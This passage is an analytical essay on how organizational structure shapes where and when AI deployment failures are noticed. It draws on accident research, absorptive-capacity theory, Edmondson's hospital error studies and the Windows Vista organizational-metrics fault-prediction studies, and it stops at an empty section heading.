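# Organizational structure and where AI deployment failures surface

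## Where a failure begins and where it is noticed

Companies, hospitals and public agencies now give AI tools work that employees used to do, and some of those tools make mistakes that cost money or hurt people. Such a mistake begins in one part of an organization, and someone in another part or outside the organization notices it, sometimes long afterwards.

A hypothetical retailer lets an AI system issue refunds. A manager changes the refund policy, but nobody updates the system's instructions, so the system begins to pay some customers too much and others too little. A clerk who reads the refund log might notice within the hour. Without such a clerk, the finance department might notice at the end of the month, when refunds are far above budget. If finance attributes the difference to a busy season, a court might be the first to recognize the error, a year later, in a lawsuit by an underpaid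 customer.

The faulty instructions are identical in all three versions. The *origin* of a failure is the decision, omission or act without which the failure would not have happened. Here, it is that nobody updated the instructions. A failure may have several origins, and the retailer may also never have given anyone the job of updating them. The *surfacing point* is the person, team, system or outside party that first recognizes the failure as a failure, which is the clerk, the finance department or the court, depending on the version. The *detection delay* is the time between the first faulty act or output and that recognition. If a clerk spots an odd refund but assumes that a supervisor approved it, the delay continues because the clerk has not recognized a failure.

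A failure begins at one of three levels, and if it surfaces inside the organization, it surfaces at one of the same three. The *team level* is the people who use the tool daily and what they know, check and say. The *process level* is the routines that connect people and teams: access permissions, review, testing, monitoring, handover, and escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The *governance level* is the choices of executives, boards and public authorities about goals, risk limits, resources and accountability. Suppose the retailer's board demanded instant refunds, and the operations department dropped its daily sample check to comply. If a clerk then finds the error, the failure began at the governance level and surfaced at the team level.

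The retailer's system is an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, whereas a simple chatbot only gives an answer. The retailer is its *deployer*, the organization that uses an AI system, whether or not it built it. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" in much the same sense. According to Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a deployer under the Act uses an AI system under its own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity, while a provider develops the system or commissions it and brings it to market or into service under its own name. The Act's definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes systems that make recommendations and systems that make decisions, so it covers both a system that suggests a refund and one that pays it.

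An agent repeats a mistake until somebody stops it, so the retailer's loss depends heavily on when the mistake is noticed. If the agent overpays 30 customers an hour by $50 each, around the clock, the loss is $1,500 if the clerk notices after an hour, about $1.1 million after a 30-day month and about $13 million after a year. A human employee who made the same mistake three times an hour in a 40-hour week would cost the company about $26,000 in a month. The agent's speed can also make the mistake easier to detect, since 30 wrong payments an hour are more conspicuous than three. The kind of damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. If it can only propose refunds, a person must approve each one. If it has credentials for the payment system, it can issue refunds without approval, and if those credentials also open the customer database, it can destroy records that correcting the accounts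 will not restore.

### Failed projects and harmful deployments

The term "AI failure" often covers both projects that yield no value and deployments that cause harm. A company that spends a year on a sales-forecasting tool, finds that its buyers ignore it, and cancels it loses the money it spent. A harmful deployment damages people, data, money or rights, whether inside or outside the deploying organization. This section is about harmful deployments.

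Useless tools and harmful ones are noticed in different ways. The people who pay for a useless tool can usually see the result in their own budget, but the people injured by a harmful one may work elsewhere or not know that a tool was involved. A count that merges the two will make managers look better at detecting failures than they are. Safety engineers do not always separate them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) counts a failed mission or a damaged reputation as a loss to analyze alongside an explosion. A tool can also become harmful without any change to its software, as the forecasting tool does once the buyers start ordering medicines by it.

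### What accident research says about detection

The best-known model of how accidents get past safeguards is the psychologist James Reason's. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, such as an alarm, a trained person or a procedure, and each has holes that open, close and move. Harm usually gets through only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes are active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the work, like the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which result from decisions by designers, procedure writers and top management and can lie dormant for years. Reason argues that an organization can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, but it needs staff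 to report near misses, and they will not do so if they expect punishment for honest errors. He cites aviation maintenance, where some 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless.

Sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA noticed a problem and continued to accept it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket, called O-rings, failed to hold back hot gas. NASA had been finding O-ring damage after flights for years. A presidential commission suggested that managers under schedule pressure had broken the rules, and Vaughan at first believed it. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she learned from NASA's own documents that the supposed violations she checked had followed NASA's procedures. After a damaged flight, engineers would note a possible danger, analyze it and reclassify it as an acceptable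 risk, and the next safe return became a precedent. Vaughan named this the *normalization of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* briefly defines the term as departures from safety protocols that become ingrained, but Vaughan found that the people involved were following the protocols.

Vaughan also explains why nobody higher up stepped in. At the lowest tier of NASA's pre-flight review, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. By the top tier, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. Outside safety regulators heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the reporting structure removes signs of danger without anyone needing to hide them. Escalation failed differently before the loss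 of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Engineers at team level were worried while the shuttle was still in orbit. They had seen launch footage of foam striking it and asked for satellite images of the damage, but NASA managers turned them down, as Vaughan relates in *NASA Revisited*.

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) treats safety as a matter of control. It describes laws, rules and plans passing down from government through regulators, companies and managers to the hazardous work, while observations and incident reports pass back up. The upper levels can act only on what those reports contain. Pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday practice toward the limit of what is safe. Where several defenses back each other up, a breach in one has no visible effect, so defenses can wear away without anyone noticing. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people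 in charge of ship design, cargo, passengers and scheduling each made choices that saved money locally, and none of them could see how the choices added up. Rasmussen also warned that tightly linked computer systems let the effects of a single decision spread fast and far, citing computerized trading in the Wall Street turbulence of 1987. That is a fair precedent for the speed of AI agents, though the trading systems had a much narrower range of action.

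*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) argues that an accident can happen without any part breaking. Its example is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told that, on any fault, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. Just after catalyst entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, a gearbox signaled low oil. The computer held the water at a low flow, as specified, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. In STAMP, Leveson's formal model of control, a controller can be a person, a program or a manager. It acts on a mental or programmed model of the process and corrects that model through feedback, which can be missing, wrong or late.

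Her 2026 paper applies this to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. The composition of a catalyst had changed over the years and nobody had retested it. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites. On the day of the explosion, the operators saw alarms and pressure swings but took them for normal, because everyone believed a runaway reaction was impossible. Government inspectors had mostly checked that the company held the right documents. There were signs of trouble at team, process and governance level, and the explosion made people connect them.

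The same research makes the "origin" of a failure hard to define. In 1995 a pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer when he needed "ROZO", and the airliner turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, all consistent with the facts, ranging from a skipped cross-check in the cockpit to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Which one is called the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops. Rasmussen goes further, arguing that if one root cause had been absent, another would very likely have triggered the accident later. Taken strictly, this undermines any definition of an origin as something without which the failure would not have happened. The practical answer is to name several origins for each failure, with the level of each, and to put more weight on the surfacing point and the detection delay, which can usually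 be tied to a name and a date.

### How far the models carry over to AI

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this applies directly to AI. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance.) They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters: organizations perceive risk poorly, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, discourage people from reporting bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

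Two of the six closely concern where failures surface. For bad news, their example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off a run that caused the bank to fail. For responsibility, they cite the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018 after its automated system failed to recognize her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although people who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. An organization can therefore assign a human reviewer to notice failures and still have nobody in a position to notice them.

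Kroll and colleagues unfairly describe Reason's Swiss cheese model as an older scheme that assumes random failure. The picture of holes drifting into line does suggest chance, but Reason wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and fall into recurrent patterns. The real difference from Rasmussen is narrower: commercial pressure can open holes in several layers at once, so an organization cannot treat its safeguards as independent. A retailer that cuts staff to save money may lose the clerk, the sample check and the finance analyst in the same quarter.

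The paper is more cautious about STAMP. It leaves open whether the method works for systems that developers shape through training data rather than step-by-step rules, and it warns that people may assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) partly answers the first question by applying Leveson's hazard analysis to a linear model that predicts sepsis in premature infants, a reinforcement-learning system for insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards. The main concepts and steps applied to all three, with adaptations for opaque models, autonomous action and complex outputs. This shows that analysts can carry out the method on AI, but not that the method prevents harm, and none of the three systems was a language-model agent with access to a company's systems.

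*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) extends Vaughan's concept to the companies that build AI, using *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues conclude that an organization can comply fully with every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. Like Kroll and colleagues, they reason largely from disasters. Many organizations rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without having a disaster, and studying famous accidents cannot show how many.

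### Structure or technology

The claim to test is that an organization's structure decides where failures surface. If so, where a failure is noticed and how long that takes would depend mainly on who sees the tool's output, who has the time and knowledge to question it, where reports go, and who holds *decision rights*, the agreed authority to approve, pause or stop an activity. They would also depend on how well the organization has learned to use the tool, which management researchers study as absorptive capacity.

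A competing view is that the technology's own behavior matters more than organizational structure. Much AI safety work is based on this view. Kroll and colleagues, who oppose it, list its usual remedies as better models, more benchmarks, alignment training, and filters that catch unsafe output. Work by researchers who emphasize structure also gives it some support. Rismani and colleagues had to adapt their method because AI models are opaque and their outputs complex. Leveson expects AI in process control to worsen the confusion that operators of automated plants already face, but she gives no data on this.

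If organizational structure determines when a failure is noticed, similar errors by similar tools should surface at different points in different organizations, and earlier where someone has the job of looking for them. If the technology determines it, the timing should depend on the type of error. A deleted database would be noticed within minutes almost anywhere, while a plausible but wrong risk score would go unnoticed for months even in a careful hospital. Failures that nobody has yet recognized appear in no record, so they are missing from any test of these claims and from figures on who detects AI incidents. The most useful comparisons are therefore between organizations that received much the same warning, or ran much the same tool, and found out at different times.

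## Absorbing new technology: evidence from hospitals

An organization that buys a new tool rarely knows at first how the tool fails. The maker and earlier users usually know more. *Absorption* is the process by which an organization learns to use a new technology and adapts its routines to it. Some of the best evidence on absorption comes from hospitals, where researchers have watched teams with the same equipment and training get very different results.

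### Absorptive capacity

Economists long treated research and development as a way to produce new information. In *Innovation and Learning*, the management scholars Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued that firms also invest in it to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Their next paper, *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what people at the firm already know. In one experiment the paper cites, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners.

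Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, gives the 1989 model as a single equation:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the knowledge the firm gains in a given period.
- M is the firm's own investment in R&D, and ΣMⱼ is the total investment of the other firms in its industry.
- θ (theta) is the share of those firms' knowledge that leaks into the public domain, from 0 to 1.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research.
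- γ (gamma) is absorptive capacity, the share of all this outside knowledge that the firm can take in and use, also from 0 to 1.

A firm keeps everything it learns from its own research but gains only the share of outside knowledge it can absorb, γ. Suppose a firm invests 10 units, its competitors together invest 100, half of their knowledge leaks out, and universities supply another 30. The outside pool is then 80 units. The firm gains 18 units if γ is 0.1 and 50 if γ is 0.5. Because γ grows with M, the firm's own R&D, a firm cannot rely only on other people's research. Each extra unit of R&D adds 1 + γ′(M)(θΣMⱼ + T) units of knowledge, where γ′(M) is the resulting rise in γ. The 1 is the knowledge the firm produces itself, and the rest is the additional outside knowledge it can now absorb.

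Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that the formula makes γ depend on the firm's own R&D and not on the amount of outside knowledge. This assumption fits AI badly, since a team of three that can keep up with one new model a year may be unable to keep up with ten. They also criticize the assumption that an extra unit of R&D always raises γ by more when the subject is harder, which cannot hold for a subject so hard that nobody at the firm can learn it. Dreyfus's own version of γ, 1 − e^(−M/δ), where δ is the difficulty, supports this criticism. In the example above, an extra unit of R&D draws about 2.2 units from the pool when δ is 5, 2.9 when it is 10, and only 0.7 when it is 100. A small training budget may therefore achieve very little with a tool that is very hard to understand.

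Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers. If firms do R&D partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is hard to learn. Basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science, because its producers did not have the firm's needs in mind. As predicted, R&D spending rose with the relevance of basic science to an industry but not with the relevance of applied science. Computer science was an exception. Although it is an applied field, it had an effect like that of some basic sciences, perhaps because it moved so fast. The test is indirect because the researchers measured what firms spent and had no direct measure of how easy the learning was.

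Cohen and Levinthal's account of how knowledge moves inside a firm is more relevant to failures. Many firms rely on a "gatekeeper", a person who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. They warn that a single gatekeeper works poorly when technology changes quickly, because nobody can predict which team will need a particular piece of information. Colleagues also need enough background to understand it. Hiring experts or consultants helps only partly, since much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and comes only from working there. A firm that stops learning in a fast-moving field may suffer "lockout", in which it no longer understands the signals that it should start again.

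They were thinking of missed business opportunities, but lockout would apply to warnings too. A bulletin about a flaw in an AI agent does little for a retailer if nobody there can tell whether its own agent has the flaw.

In 2002 Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into *potential* capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and *realized* capacity, the ability to transform that knowledge and use it. A firm can have plenty of the first and little of the second. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) reports that General Motors redesigned a seat bracket with the help of software, which cut its weight by 40% and raised its strength by 20%. The company never manufactured the new bracket, because its supply chain could handle only stamped steel. Safety knowledge can go unused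 in the same way if a deployer sends its staff on a course about AI errors but keeps a refund routine that gives them no time to check anything.

### Sixteen hospitals and one new operation

In the late 1990s, heart surgeons began using a device that let them operate through small incisions. It replaced the clamp that surgeons conventionally place on the aorta, the body's main artery, with a balloon inside the artery. Psych Safety's *Disrupted Routines* explains that the surgeon could not see or feel the balloon directly and depended on colleagues to read the monitors and speak up. A surgeon used to giving orders had to become a member of a team. Conventional heart surgery also relies on highly precise routines. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) describes how the new technology disrupted those routines and forced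 teams to relearn how to work together.

The same three researchers, from Harvard Business School, studied 16 hospitals that adopted the device. All 16 had top-tier heart surgery departments, and HospiMedica's *Teamwork Helps Surgeons Learn Procedures Faster* (2001) reports that all had the same three-day training. The researchers and an assistant conducted 165 interviews over five months in 1998. The researchers then ranked the hospitals on an index of successful adoption, built from clinical data on the 669 operations the hospitals performed with the device in their first six months.

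In *Disrupted Routines*, Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano trace the striking differences between the hospitals to how each team learned. At the successful hospitals, surgeons chose their teams carefully and persuaded the members that the project needed them. The teams rehearsed before operating on their first patient. During the early operations, the surgeons made it easy for nurses and technicians to speak up, and the teams discussed what they were learning.

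The hospital's traits mattered less. Edmondson (2003) notes in *Framing for Learning* that earlier research had linked successful adoption to support from top management, spare resources and experience with innovation. None of these clearly separated the successful hospitals from the rest, and neither did the surgeon's rank or whether the hospital was academic. With only 16 hospitals, this is weak evidence that such traits have no effect. People at a hospital where the operation was going well may also have described their team more warmly.

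A second paper, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson's *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning* (2001), used a more objective measure, the length of the operation, for 660 patients at the 16 hospitals. Hospitals became faster with practice, but some improved much more per operation than others. INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001) points out that a hospital with fewer cases could therefore become faster than a more experienced one. In its introduction to an interview with Edmondson, Cath Lab Digest (2002) says that teams that work as a unit learned faster, and contrasts them with a surgeon assisted by interchangeable staff.

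The two papers use data from the same 16 hospitals, so they do not independently confirm each other. They still come close to the comparison needed for the structural view of failure, because the teams had the same tool and training course but different results. However, the papers measure adoption and speed, and a team can adopt a device eagerly and operate quickly while missing its faults. Edmondson's earlier work on medication is better evidence on noticing mistakes.

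### Why better-led nursing units recorded more errors

Edmondson's 1996 paper begins with a patient recovering from heart surgery. An evening nurse found a bag of lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents blood clots. By then the patient had been on the unit for more than 24 hours, and at least six professionals had been responsible for the patient's care since the prescription. Edmondson considered the later failures to notice the error as critical as the original mistake, according to Psych Safety's detailed summary, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

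She expected units with better leadership to make fewer medication errors. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patient charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists also completed a survey about their unit. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

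Instead, units that rated their nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with the coaching ratings was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. The second researcher's ranking also matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no such pattern, so the better-led units did not simply have patients who reacted badly more often.

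Edmondson concluded that good managers made staff more willing to report errors. The strongest support is that coaching correlated more strongly with errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than with errors that investigators also found in the charts (0.31, not statistically significant). With only eight units, though, a gap that wide could still be due to chance. She also could not establish how many errors each unit made, because the data contained only the errors that somebody had found.

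The units also differed in atmosphere. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes authoritarian units where nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and where one nurse who had made a mistake felt treated like a naughty two-year-old. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson told the magazine that these differences were features of small groups of four to 20 people, not of a whole hospital's culture. If that is right, a company-wide policy on speaking up will have very uneven effects, and an executive who looks only at the company average will miss this variation.

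A count of reported errors can mislead managers. If one unit makes 10 errors and its staff report 80% of them, while another makes 20 and its staff report 15%, managers see eight errors from the first and three from the second. The second unit appears far safer even though it makes twice as many errors. A manager who rewards low counts will reward the second unit and give the first a reason to report less.

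### Workarounds

People also keep quiet about failures for a reason that has less to do with fear. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning tasks done wrongly or needlessly, and 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing, broken or late, for example.

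For 93% of the problems, the nurses used a *workaround*, a local fix that lets work continue while the cause stays in place, unreported to anyone who could remove it. One night nurse who ran out of clean sheets took several sets from another unit's shelves. Her patients had clean beds, but the other unit had fewer sheets, and whoever supplied the linen did not learn of the shortage. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to such problems.

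The researchers counted a response as better if the nurse did as little as call attention to the problem, yet only 7% of responses met that standard. In one of these cases, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping child to a cancer unit and left intensive care's specialized bed there. The cancer nurse could have just returned the bed, but she also phoned the intensive-care manager to explain the mistake, and began by saying that she did not want to get anyone in trouble.

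The nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed an average of 45 minutes late without pay. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths: a tradition of personal responsibility, efficient staffing that leaves no spare time, and self-reliant units whose managers are often elsewhere. Most of the nurses they interviewed took pride in getting around obstacles on their own, and most believed their manager expected it. The cause of a problem also often lay in a department over which nurses had no authority, since 91% of the problems involved a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse.

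The study has limits. A third of the observation took place in one small hospital's intensive-care unit, and nurses may behave differently with a researcher beside them. The study also did not test the remedies it proposes, such as having managers on every shift who act on what they hear.

Workarounds complicate the idea of a surfacing point. The nurse with no sheets recognized the failure at once, so the detection delay was practically zero, but the fault remained. At the retailer with the refund agent, a clerk might correct every wrong payment by hand. The finance department would then see a normal month, and the faulty instructions would stay in place until the clerk went on vacation. It is therefore worth recording both when someone first recognized a failure and when someone with the authority to remove its cause learned of it.

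### From operating rooms to AI

People often cite two figures as evidence that companies fail with AI for similar organizational reasons. The first comes from RAND, an American research institute, which interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for a 2024 report on why AI projects fail. According to McClure and Gerdau, 84% of those who worked in industry named leadership problems as the main cause. The other causes were poor data, enthusiasm for fashionable technology, weak infrastructure and tasks too difficult for current AI.

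The 84% figure reflects the opinions of people who build AI systems, and leaders might have blamed the engineers instead. Interviews about failed projects also cannot show how often successful projects had equally poor leadership. McClure and Gerdau, who are consultants, first report the figure correctly as a share of interviewees, but later write as if leadership had caused 84% of failures. They also cite estimates that over 80% of AI projects fail, a rate that could not have been measured from 65 interviews.

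The second figure, that 95% of corporate AI pilots bring no return, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of some 300 publicly announced projects. None of these is a random sample of companies. For AI tools built for specific business tasks, the report found that 60% of organizations had evaluated one, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. So a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool, a much higher share than the 95% figure suggests. The report also looked for a measurable effect on profit soon after the pilot, a test that many useful tools would fail. Its data are from the first half of 2025, and AI tools have improved greatly since.

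Even if both figures were exact, they would measure how many projects fail, not how many deployments cause harm. A refund agent that underpays customers without anyone noticing might count as one of the successful 5%. McClure and Gerdau also cite a more relevant finding, that executives estimate 4% of their employees use generative AI extensively, while the true share is about three times as high. These employees often use tools that the company has not approved. Managers can't easily notice failures in tools they don't know their staff are using.

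The hospital studies are better evidence, but AI differs from a surgical device in two relevant ways. The heart team worked in one room on one patient, while an AI agent's work may cross several departments. The device also stayed the same between operations, whereas an agent's supplier can change the underlying model overnight, so what staff have learned about its mistakes can go out of date.

Mistakes by AI are also harder to notice than missing sheets on a hospital ward, because a wrong refund can look exactly like a right one. Most of the failures in Tucker and Edmondson's study were obvious, and the researchers point out that people are by definition unaware of their own errors while making them. An open, well-led team will report more of the failures it notices, but it cannot report those nobody has noticed. Here the hospital evidence leaves room for the rival view that the technology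 largely determines when a failure is discovered.

Edmondson could not separate the errors that hospital units made from the errors that people found. A company that logs everything its AI agent does can come much closer. Suppose the agent pays 20,000 refunds in a month, and a reviewer checks a random 500 against the policy and finds ten wrong. That suggests about 400 wrong refunds in all. If staff reported 40, they reported only about one in ten, so a low count from the refund team does not mean the agent made few errors. This method requires a reviewer who can recognize an error, but for some uses of AI, such as predicting which patients will fall ill, nobody can tell at the time whether the output is right.

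## Windows Vista: the organization chart as a predictor of faults

The hospital studies followed small teams, but thousands of engineers may work on one large software product. Company records show who changed each part of the product and whom they reported to. Researchers at Microsoft used such records to predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail, without looking at the code.

### Conway's law

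The idea behind their work goes back to Conway (1968), who argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that organizations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. Two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed how to connect them, so every connection in the product needs a line of communication between people. In one of Conway's examples, a research organization had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. The five people assigned to the first compiler produced one that ran in five phases, and the three assigned to the second produced one that ran in three.

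Conway later recounted that *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because its thesis was unproved. The computer scientist Fred Brooks then made the thesis famous as "Conway's law". The journal's objection was reasonable, since Conway's argument is mostly logical, and he admits in a footnote that it may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation between designers.

The law still suggests looking for faults where parts of the product depend on each other but their makers rarely talk. A large organization will have some of these parts because it has to limit who talks to whom. Ten people can form 45 pairs, but 100 people can form 4,950.

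*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains why a company with good engineers can still overlook such a dependency. It distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together. A ceiling fan maker, for example, might have a motor group and a blade group that meet weekly to discuss the issues that matter in a ceiling fan. If the company starts making portable fans from similar parts, the motor and the blade affect each other in new ways, but the groups may keep discussing the old issues until the product fails.

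Their main case is Kasper Instruments, which made machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In its older machines, the stencil for the pattern touched the wafer. In 1973 Kasper introduced a machine that could also hold the stencil slightly above the wafer, which made the accuracy of the gap critical. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed wafer-processing errors, the main cause of trouble with its older machines. Canon later brought out a machine with a redesigned gap mechanism, and a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

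Kasper's customers had reported the fault, but the company filed their reports under the wrong cause. Henderson and Clark found that the market leader failed to adapt in all four such changes in the industry. However, they chose the industry partly because it offered several examples, and Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of top management.

### Eight measures of an organization

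In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied the 3,404 binaries, or compiled files, that made up Windows Vista, a product with over 50 million lines of code. For each binary, they calculated eight measures from the log of code changes and Microsoft's staff records.

"The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality" explains its measures with an imaginary company of 100 people in three divisions. 32 of its engineers made 250 edits to one binary, with 200 coming from one division, 40 from another and 10 from the third. The binary's "owner" is the lowest-ranking manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits.

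| Measure | Value in the example | Expected sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees who edited the binary | 32 | A high number |
| Former employees who edited it | 0 | A high number |
| Edits | 250 | A high number |
| Owner's level in the hierarchy | Two levels below a division head | An owner near the top |
| Owner's staff as a share of the division | 7 of 30 (23%) | A high share |
| Share of edits from the owner's division | 200 of 250 (80%) | A low share |
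| Share of the editing engineers who report to the owner | 5 of 32 (16%) | A low share |
| Divisions that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | A high number |

The example shows why one measure of ownership is not enough. The binary seems to have a clear owner, because five engineers under one manager made 190 of the 250 edits, but 27 other engineers made the remaining 60, and each could have misunderstood something.

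### How well the measures predicted failures

The researchers combined the measures by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + a₁X₁ + … + a₈X₈))

Here p is the probability that a binary is failure-prone, the X's are its eight measures, and c and the a's are numbers chosen to fit the data. A binary counted as failure-prone if its failures in the first six months after release exceeded a statistical threshold. The researchers fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, flagging every binary with p above 0.5. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

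The researchers judged the predictions by precision and recall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 binaries are failure-prone, and a model flags 195, of which 168 are failure-prone. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that are failure-prone, 168 out of 195, or 86%. Recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged, 168 out of 200, or 84%. The model has raised 27 false alarms and missed 32 failure-prone binaries. Both measures matter, because a model that flagged all 1,000 binaries would have perfect recall but only 20% precision.

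The model built from organizational data predicted failure-prone Vista binaries with 86.2% precision and 84.0% recall. Nagappan and colleagues also built five models from more conventional data, such as the complexity of the code and the number of bugs found before release, and all five did worse on both measures. The comparison with known bugs is the most relevant to detection, because the study looked at failures that Microsoft had not prevented before release. The record of who had worked on a binary predicted those failures better than the number of bugs already found in it.

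However, the organizational measures were not fully separate from the code measures they were compared with. The number of edits is one of the eight organizational measures and also one of the three in the rival model of "code churn", meaning how much the code changed. Counting edits and editors also requires no organization chart.

### What later studies confirmed

Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues repeated the study outside Microsoft in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (2015), using 1.5 million lines of a large database product. They predicted defects in 4,855 functions, which are much smaller units than binaries, and had to reconstruct the organization chart from records of who handled each issue.

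| Data used by the model | Vista: precision | Vista: recall | Database: precision | Database: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61% | 80.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% | No data | No data |
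| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% | No data | No data |

Organization again predicted faults better than code churn, but known bugs now predicted them best. (The paper's text swaps the precision and recall of the known-bugs model. If the text is right, that model had by far the best precision but slightly lower recall than the organizational model.) The switch from binaries to functions may explain part of the difference. Even so, the Vista result does not support a general rule that organization predicts faults best.

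The replication also weakens the case for using all eight measures. No developer had left the project, so only seven could be tested. Caglayan and colleagues kept four: the number of engineers, the number of edits, and the two that compare the owner's staff with the division and with all the editing engineers. The number of edits narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The owner's level in the hierarchy, the measure most directly tied to the chart, added nothing detectable. Nagappan and colleagues had argued that every measure was needed because a principal component analysis, which looks for overlap between measures, produced eight components. Caglayan and colleagues pointed out that the method always produces as many components as there are measures, so the result does not support keeping all eight.

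Other studies tested the simpler idea that code fails less often when one person does most of the work on it. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues) found that ownership was related to failures in Vista and Windows 7. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the same relationship in Vista and the open-source programs Eclipse and Firefox, though its strength varied.

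In *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka extended the work to Office, Office 365, Exchange and another release of Windows. They examined individual files and directories. For directories, the share of minor contributors (people who made less than half of the changes) correlated with the number of bugs at between 0.51 and 0.69. The correlation for the number of different managers whose staff had worked on the files ranged from −0.02 to 0.40. Bugs were therefore more consistently associated with the share of minor contributors than with how many branches of the hierarchy the contributors came from.

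Their interviews suggest why. The Office division deliberately discouraged individual ownership, but an expert in each area approved changes. Engineers there were not worried about files they knew were shared, only about files they learned several groups were changing without their knowledge. These two situations look the same on an organization chart, but a reviewer is likely to catch a mistake when the sharing is known and may not know of the change otherwise.

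Physical distance seems to matter less than one might expect. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, compared failures in Vista components built at one site with failures in those built at several. Caglayan and colleagues describe the difference as negligible. This fits Conway's law if engineers at different sites still communicated well, but the comparison alone cannot show that they did.

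### Why prediction does not prove cause

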